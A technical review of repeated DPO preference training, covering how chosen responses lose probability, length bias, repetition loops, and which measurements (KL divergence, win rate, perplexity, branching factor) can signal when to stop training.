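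This may work partly as a hidden length penalty. The policy's own responses had an average log-probability of about −0.27 per token, so an extra 100 tokens typically lower the total log-probability by 27. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and otherwise similar, the pair starts the round with a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.5. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.79.

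Over several rounds, the altered loss gave shorter answers than DPO at similar scores. The probability of the chosen responses fell even as performance improved. Adding a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term to the altered loss slowed that fall and improved scores at a given length, whereas adding one to plain DPO had only a marginal effect.

The altered loss has a hidden cost when the reference is refreshed. Following the earlier derivation, the best policy after one round is

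$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\,1+\alpha}\; e^{\,r/\beta}$$

Each round therefore sharpens the policy even if every response is equally good. If three responses with equal rewards start at probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, four rounds at α = 0.5 would change these to 92%, 7% and 1%, while ordinary DPO would leave them unchanged. Real rounds stop well short of the optimum this calculation assumes, and the NLL term changes that optimum. Still, diversity could fall without win rates or answer lengths showing a problem.

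### Divergences that resist displacement

Other researchers have replaced the KL penalty itself. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) study penalties of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,f(t_y)$, where $t_y$ is the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference's. For KL, $f(t) = t\log t$.

They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the training pairs. With KL divergence, this penalty is smallest when each of those responses has fallen to 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If some response outside the pairs has at least as high a reward as those in the pairs, the best policy for this objective gives every response in the pairs at most 37% of its reference probability.

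A function whose minimum is at *t* = 1 or above removes this incentive. Pipano and colleagues prove that such a minimum is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. A drop to 37% is only one unit of log-probability, whereas Razin and colleagues measured average falls of around 50 units. The proof therefore gives a reason why the probability falls, but explains little of the size of the fall.

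SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which replaces each log *t* in the DPO loss with (log *t*)/*t*. When the chosen response loses probability, *t* shrinks and the pull back towards the reference grows rapidly.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO and with SquaredPO, for one round of four epochs with β = 0.01. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model. The DPO summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The SquaredPO summaries won 50.8%, 50.6% and 51.0%. Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

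SquaredPO clearly avoided the decline but hardly improved the model, possibly because of how its formula defines the margin. To reach a margin of 2 by lowering only the rejected response's log-probability, DPO has to lower it by 200 at this β, while SquaredPO has to lower it by only 3.9. Raising the chosen response beyond e (about 2.7) times its reference probability reduces the SquaredPO margin. The method may therefore protect the policy mainly by keeping it near the reference. A DPO run with a larger β would have been a useful second baseline.

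### Learning from similar pairs without a gradient

In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) run DPO only on pairs whose two responses differ by more than 3 in log-probability under the reference model. They then train on the remaining pairs with their own method, ComPO. At each step, ComPO tries at least 1,600 small random changes to the model's output layer, checks which ones make the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and combines the results into one update.

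ComPO can fairly be compared with DPO on all the pairs and with DPO without the similar ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these two baselines had length-controlled win rates of 32.6% and 32.9%, and ComPO had 35.8%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, ComPO raised the rate from 24.1% with ordinary DPO to 26.2%, but lowered the win rate on the harder Arena-Hard prompts from 14.4% to 10.5%.

Removing the similar pairs made little difference by itself. Razin and colleagues did benefit from CHES filtering, so the gap in log-probability may be a poor way to find harmful pairs. In the published trials on individual pairs, the chosen response's probability held steady or rose, but the gains were often only a few hundredths of a log unit. ComPO also takes a lot of computing power, using 30 graphics processors for a single pass of 100 steps. These comparisons cover one round of training.

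### Who writes the responses

A response in a training pair is on-policy if the current policy wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. Yan and colleagues tested all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses on maths problems with two Baichuan2 models. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B. The scores are the share of solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

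| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Policy | Policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset | Policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Policy | Weaker model | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Weaker model | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs gave the best results at both model sizes, and the probability of their rejected responses fell most slowly. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the harm came from the off-policy rejected responses, as the squeezing account predicts. The larger model fits that account less well, since its second-best result came from fully off-policy pairs. GPT-4 had picked the best and worst of eight attempts by the policy to form the on-policy pairs, so they differed from the off-policy pairs in more than their source.

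These results favour generating new pairs each round. But newly generated pairs are also more alike, and in *AIPO* they made answers longer, so switching to on-policy data may reduce squeezing but increase length bias.

Yan and colleagues also tried weakening the push against rejected responses by giving them a smaller β than the chosen ones. This beat plain DPO on maths. With the chosen β at 0.1, scores on poems that had to follow a strict form stopped improving consistently once the rejected β fell below about 0.08. They suggest that training then begins to resemble SFT.

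### Repetitive text as the rejected response

DPO can also repair a loss of fluency. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe page images, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes repeat a word or passage until they reach the token limit. After SFT, the team collected transcriptions from four models, had a larger model grade them, and used transcriptions that looped as the rejected responses wherever possible. This gave 49,170 pairs for one round of DPO of three to five epochs.

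The test set had 496 pages. A page counted as a loop if the output reached the token limit and contained repeated passages. The table shows page counts calculated from the published percentages. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the text matches a correct transcription.

| Model | Loops after SFT | Loops after DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
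| Gemma-3-4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |

Loops became rarer in all five models. (The paper gives two figures for olmOCR.) Qwen2.5-VL-3B's loop rate fell from 3.23% to 1.41%, but its transcriptions got worse. It had looped on only 3 pages before any fine-tuning, so DPO removed only about two-thirds of the loops that SFT had added. Gemma's result is the strongest, because 60 fewer loops can't plausibly be due to chance.

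Cardoso and colleagues credit the rejected responses that contained loops. It is hard to say how much these responses mattered without a DPO run that left them out, because the other pairs also taught the models to transcribe better.

Theory still gives good reason to expect them to help. Once a loop has started, most of the tokens whose probability DPO lowers are already very likely. Lowering the probability of likely tokens spreads probability across the alternatives, as in the earlier four-token example. A loop may therefore be an unusually safe rejected response, even if another model wrote it.

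Later rounds would probably bring smaller gains, because a model that rarely loops produces few new examples of looping. Reusing the old examples would still train the model against looping, but not against new kinds of repetition.

### Whether the protection lasts

Several of these methods measure how far a response's log-probability has fallen below the reference model's, so they stop penalising earlier drops once the reference is updated. Suppose a chosen response drops from −50 to −60 in one round under DPO-Positive. If −60 becomes the new reference value, the penalty returns to zero, and nothing in the loss pulls the response back to −50. SquaredPO has the same limitation because, although it pulls the model strongly towards the reference, the reference can change every round.

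Under Bounded-DPO, the chosen response keeps at least half its reference probability as long as the loss never rises. If the reference is refreshed each round, a response chosen in every round could fall to a half of its original probability, then a quarter, and after ten rounds about a thousandth. That is a fall of only 6.9 units of log-probability, far less than Razin and colleagues measured in a single round of DPO. If the guarantee held in real training, it would postpone serious displacement for a very long time, but the proof covers only one training pair.

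The NLL term does not depend on the reference model, so refreshing that model does not change the term. However, it helps maintain the probability of only the current chosen responses. If the policy generates all the pairs and has stopped producing some kinds of good answer, the term can't restore them, and it makes the remaining kinds more likely. Mixing in older pairs or human text would address this more directly.

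The multi-round results are also mixed. Pang and colleagues' gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth, a plateau rather than a decline. *AIPO*'s main comparison reports each model's best round on Arena-Hard, so a decline in later rounds would not show. SquaredPO's win rates stayed stable over repeated epochs with a fixed reference, which is a less demanding test than several refreshed rounds.

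The added terms can therefore keep the chosen responses' probability from falling, at least for a few rounds, but they probably only delay the other kinds of damage. If the labels keep favouring long answers or a narrow set of answers, an NLL term will reinforce those answers too, and a stronger penalty will mostly slow the policy's movement towards them.

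## Measurements that could tell a developer when to stop

The figures that training software usually displays, such as the loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly, are little help in deciding whether to run another round of DPO. The most detailed evidence on which measurements do track quality comes from the over-optimisation study by Rafailov and colleagues.

### Win rate against KL divergence

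They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. At each size they ran DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model and had GPT-4 compare the policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, although the largest model's win rate hardly fell under IPO. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the others, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. A value of β that is safe for one model may therefore be too low for another.

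The least constrained policies peaked at a quarter of an epoch, which is about 180 steps at the reported batch size of 128 and only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up. The timing is approximate because the published curves have only four checkpoints before the end of the epoch.

These results date from 2024, and the Pythia models are small and old by 2026 standards. The decline also occurs in newer models, but at different times. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 billion parameters and more on UltraFeedback. The models' win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped. Liu and colleagues saw no significant gain after one epoch on their first-round data. No fixed number of steps or epochs would have suited all three studies.

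### The fitted curve and its peak

Rafailov and colleagues fitted their win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the data. The derivative is *a* − *b* − *b* log *d*, so the curve peaks at

$$d^* = e^{\,a/b-1}$$

where its height is $b\,d^*$. For example, suppose *R* is the gain in win rate in percentage points, with *a* = 12 and *b* = 5. The peak is then at *d* = 4.06, a KL divergence of 16.4.

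| KL divergence | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.4 | 32.9 | 65.8 | 121.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gain in win rate (points) | 17.2 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Stopping at half or twice the best divergence lowers the win rate by less than 2 points, while a win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. A developer therefore doesn't need to find the exact peak, and would struggle to find it with a test of that size.

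The formula is less useful for forecasting. To estimate *a* and *b* well, a developer needs results from beyond the peak, and by then the policy has declined. A quadratic in *d* also fitted the data about as well. In the example, a quadratic with the same starting point and peak would reach zero at a divergence of 65.8, where the original formula still predicts a gain of 12.4 points. In repeated DPO, new labels could also change the curve from one round to the next.

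### Loss, accuracy and early stopping

For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward ranked the preference pairs. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss did not predict win rate any better.

They suggest an explanation based on how the implicit reward assigns a value to an unfinished answer. That value depends on the model's estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never appeared in the training pairs. As β gets smaller, the value approaches the highest of these estimates. Suppose 100 next tokens are equally likely under the reference and all are really worth 0, but the model's estimate for one of them is wrongly 1. This error raises the value of the unfinished answer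 by 0.02 at β = 1 and by 0.54 at β = 0.1. A model can therefore rank the training pairs well and still favour a bad continuation.

A developer who stops training at the lowest loss on held-out pairs can miss the best checkpoint. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), the held-out loss was lowest after one epoch, but the reward on validation prompts was slightly higher after half an epoch, so this rule stopped training slightly too late. Barla and colleagues found that better win rates went with higher loss, and that the checkpoint with the lowest loss did not have the best win rate. Their win rates kept rising for a few epochs, so the rule probably stopped those runs too early.

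Developers can monitor the quality of generated text during training by generating and judging answers at each checkpoint, though this is expensive. Those who repeat DPO with new responses have to generate text between rounds anyway. Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping is not an option because nobody can monitor that quality, which is too strong.

Their alternative is to train several policies on separate parts of the data and favour answers to which they all assign fairly high probability. With enough policies, the win rate rose and then levelled off. But the method combines the policies only when it generates text, so it doesn't produce a single model that could start another round. They recommend it for the last step of training.

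### A KL budget from the number of comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response has a probability *p* of being relevant to a given prompt. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* from the original policy, the average gain in reward cannot exceed

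$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The data limit arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to any one prompt. The labels carry no information about the others. At best, the policy can pick the relevant response with the highest reward, and the expected maximum of *n* normal draws grows only as the square root of log *n*.

Once *K* reaches log(1 + 2*pM*), moving further cannot raise this limit. For 20,000 comparisons, the threshold is 10.6 if every response is relevant to every prompt and 6.0 if only 1% are. The formula therefore gives a developer who doesn't know *p* only a rough budget. Doubling the data adds at most 0.7 to the threshold.

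To test the relation with *M*, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model picked the best of up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest model, trained on clean labels, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, log *M* explained 99.0%, and the square root of *M* explained only 80.3%. These results support slow growth well but barely distinguish between the two logarithmic formulas.

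The result does not apply directly to repeated DPO. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but does not predict where quality falls, because a policy can also diverge in ways that bring no gain. The experiments selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy. The proof also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the rewards, but in repeated DPO earlier labels shape the policy that generates later pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and this kind of adaptive data collection to future work.

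If the formula held across rounds, a single threshold would have to cover the whole run. Four rounds of 20,000 comparisons would raise that threshold by only 1.4 compared with a single round. A developer who instead allowed a divergence of 10.6 from the latest reference in every round could end up far above the threshold.

### Distance from the original model

With a refreshed reference, a developer can measure KL divergence from the original model or from the previous policy. The two measurements can give opposite impressions. In the earlier example of compounding, an odd response starts at 1%, and each round with a refreshed reference multiplies its odds by 7.4.

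| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability of the odd response | 6.9% | 35.5% | 80.3% | 96.8% |
| KL from the previous policy | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| KL from the original model | 0.08 | 0.99 | 3.20 | 4.32 |

The per-round divergences add up to 0.96, less than a quarter of the total divergence. In the fourth round the policy gives the odd response almost every time, even though the per-round divergence falls to 0.12, which could suggest that the run is settling down safely.

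The figures don't add up because each one averages over a different policy's responses. The log-ratios do add up across rounds, so the total divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T}\log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}$$

Every term is an average over the final policy's responses, which the earlier rounds made more likely. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Four equal rounds therefore give about 16 times the divergence of one round if they all move in the same direction, and about four times if their directions are unrelated.

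Comparing the total with the sum of the per-round figures could show whether successive rounds move the policy in the same direction. Consistent movement alone isn't evidence of a problem, since good labels also produce it. But if answers are also getting worse, a total far above the sum would suggest a consistent bias more than random label errors.

A developer can estimate the current policy's total divergence from the original model by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for each response to the original model's. This requires keeping the original model and running it once over each response. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so responses that become four times as long have four times the divergence at the same drift per token. The average per token is therefore worth recording too.

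*TPMM-DPO* describes over-optimisation as biased updates that continue once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor. Divergence from a drifting reference cannot show when the reference has become unreliable. None of the multi-round studies discussed here reports both distances, so the value of these distances as a stopping signal is untested.

### Probability of the chosen responses

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, recommends watching the implicit reward of the chosen responses, which turns negative when the trained model gives them a lower probability than the reference model does. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as a customer-service agent, using 161 preference pairs taken from points where successful and failed conversations diverged. Tang gives figures for three of the 16 DPO configurations.

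| β | Steps | Chosen implicit reward | Margin | Accuracy on pairs | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Improved in three of four service areas |
| 0.20 | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Score for banking fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost existing skills in airline and retail tasks |

The worst of the three configurations had the largest margin and the highest accuracy, while the chosen reward ranked all three correctly. But the successful run also had the fewest steps, though at the reported batch size these already amount to about five passes over the data. Its chosen reward was barely above zero, and the pairs came from the same tasks that Tang used for testing.

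Zero is not a safe stopping threshold in general for the log-probability of the chosen responses relative to the reference model, because win rates in the summarisation experiments of Rafailov and colleagues at first improved as those responses lost probability. If the reference model is updated each round, the measure also returns to zero at the start of each round, which hides earlier losses. A developer would have to track log-probabilities against the original model on a fixed set of good answers, and even then a fall would be a reason to read some outputs, not to stop training.

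### Win rate on held-out prompts

A win rate on new prompts is the most direct of these signals, but it is noisy. A developer might stop whenever the win rate against a fixed opponent is lower than in the previous round. The next table gives the chance that sampling error reverses the sign of a real 2-point change, which would lead the developer to stop although the policy has improved, or to continue although it has got worse.

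| Prompts per round | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of error | 33% | 26% | 19% | 10% | 4% |

The calculation assumes win rates near 50%, no ties and independent errors. Using the same prompts in both rounds should make the comparison more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one policy is usually hard for the next. Waiting for the win rate to fall twice in a row before stopping reduces false alarms but takes one more round, and a developer who has saved every policy can still return to an earlier one.

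Testing on more prompts does not correct a judge's bias. The reward model that labels the training pairs is an especially poor judge, because training selects for responses it scores highly. In the length-penalised run by Liu and colleagues, the average reward rose from −6.57 to −5.28 and then to −4.31, while accuracy on grade-school maths fell.

### Answer length

Response length is easy to measure, and its growth can reveal that a policy is exploiting a judge's bias. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tracked two runs over two epochs of Anthropic's dialogue data, one with ordinary DPO and one with a length penalty. The ordinary run's win rate peaked early in the first epoch, after which only its average length and KL divergence kept rising. In the penalised run, length hardly changed and the win rate improved throughout, even though the KL divergence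 also rose slowly.

Divergence could therefore rise while the model was still improving, but longer answers without a higher win rate were a warning sign. The suggested explanation is that a model trained with ordinary DPO quickly learns to write longer answers, which the evaluator favours, and then fails to learn subtler qualities.

A policy can be over-optimised even when the length of its answers holds steady. Rafailov and colleagues tried the same kind of penalty on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and its win rate still fell at high divergence. They also measured how well the length of an answer predicts its implicit reward. The relation was stronger in weaker models and in policies that had stayed closer to the reference, so a strong relation does not indicate that a policy has moved too far.

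### Perplexity and repetition

Perplexity, the exponential of the average −log probability per token, can improve as text becomes repetitive, because a language model easily predicts a passage that has already appeared. For example, a model might give each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 10% the first time and 90% in every later copy. Perplexity would then fall from 10 for the sentence alone to 1.4 for ten copies in a row.

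*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* avoids this by cutting the text into blocks and hiding everything before each block:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\mathrm{block}}=\big(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\big)^{-1/n}$$

*n* is the number of tokens in the block, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to the block's *i*-th token given only the earlier tokens in that block. If each block contains one copy of the sentence, the earlier copies are never in the model's context, so every block scores 10.

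Block perplexity stops repetition from lowering the score, but it doesn't detect repetition, because ten copies of a normal sentence score the same as one. Repetition can still lower the score when the repeated unit is shorter than the block. With the same probabilities, a single word repeated ten times within one block would still score 1.4.

The difference between ordinary perplexity and block perplexity, which are 1.4 and 10 in the example, may be more informative. Healthy text also shows a difference, because earlier sentences help to predict later ones, so a developer would need to compare the difference with its value before the first round. The same fixed model should do the scoring every time, because a policy that scores its own text will assign high probability to its new habits.

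Developers should track simple counts alongside both measures. The share of answers that reach the token limit reveals endless loops, and the number of repeated word sequences reveals shorter ones. In the trait experiment behind block perplexity, average sentence length showed a change that the coherence judge mostly missed.

### Entropy and the value of extra samples

That experiment also comes closest to testing a signal across rounds of DPO. The branching factor (the effective number of options for the next token) dropped sharply in the three runs that lost coherence. The paper reports no such drop in a run that stayed coherent, so a rule based on sharp drops would have flagged the right runs.

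But this reading comes after the fact. The paper does not show that the branching factor fell before coherence did, so a fall in the branching factor may give no early warning. The rule would also have missed the growth of the unwanted trait in the other runs with at least 80 pairs per round, where the branching factor rose.

Another possible signal is how much a policy's win rate rises when a reward model picks the best of several answers. After the third round, the penalised model of Liu and colleagues had a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% with one answer per prompt, 58.7% with the best of 8 and 61.6% with the best of 64. The policy could evidently still write better answers than its typical one, so a fourth round would have had better answers to train on. If this gain shrank towards zero, new pairs would contain little useful information. Liu and colleagues measured the gain only once,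 so nobody knows how it changes before a decline.

### Rules for stopping between rounds

A limited search found no paper that tests a stopping rule across rounds of DPO. The tests it found within a single run compare a few checkpoints or settings, and none reports how often its rule gives a false alarm or misses a decline. Individual cases still show how simple rules can fail.

| Rule | False alarm | Missed problem |
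|---|---|---|
| Stop when held-out loss rises | Barla and colleagues: better win rates went with higher loss | *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*: reward was already slightly lower at the lowest loss |
| Stop when chosen responses lose probability | Razin and colleagues: refusals rose after training on filtered pairs | Pang and colleagues: plain DPO brought no gain on competition maths although the probability did not fall |
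| Stop when answers get longer | Tu and colleagues: maths accuracy rose over six rounds | Liu and colleagues: arithmetic got worse at steady length |
| Stop when the plain win rate falls | None found | Liu and colleagues: it rose without the length penalty while results on harder prompts fell |
| Stop when the branching factor falls sharply | None found | *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*: an unwanted trait grew |

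These cases come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to estimate how common each error is. To measure that, researchers would need to continue many runs well past their best round, fix the stopping rule in advance, and use separate prompts to decide when quality had really fallen.

### A check after each round

Before the first round, a developer should save the original model, record all the measurements below for it, and set aside prompts that will never be used for training. Three parts of the check have direct support from experiments, although mostly from single rounds:

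1. Judge newly generated answers instead of relying on loss, margin or accuracy on pairs.
2. Use a length-controlled win rate together with a different kind of test, preferably one with an answer key. Published runs have improved on one test while getting worse on another.
3. Record KL divergence from the original model. Within one round, win rates rise and then fall as it grows, but the turning point differs between models.

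The other parts are inferences from theory or from a few runs, and no study has established thresholds for them:

4. Record KL divergence from the previous policy as well, and give both distances per response and per token.
5. Compare ordinary perplexity, block perplexity, sentence length, repeated sequences and the share of answers that reach the token limit with their values before the first round.
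6. Sample several answers per prompt to measure the branching factor and the gain from picking the best one.
7. If the win rate falls, repeat the comparison on fresh prompts. If it falls again, return to the best saved policy. If the win rate rises but another test or the repetition counts get worse, read a sample of answers and correct the labels or the length bias before starting another round.
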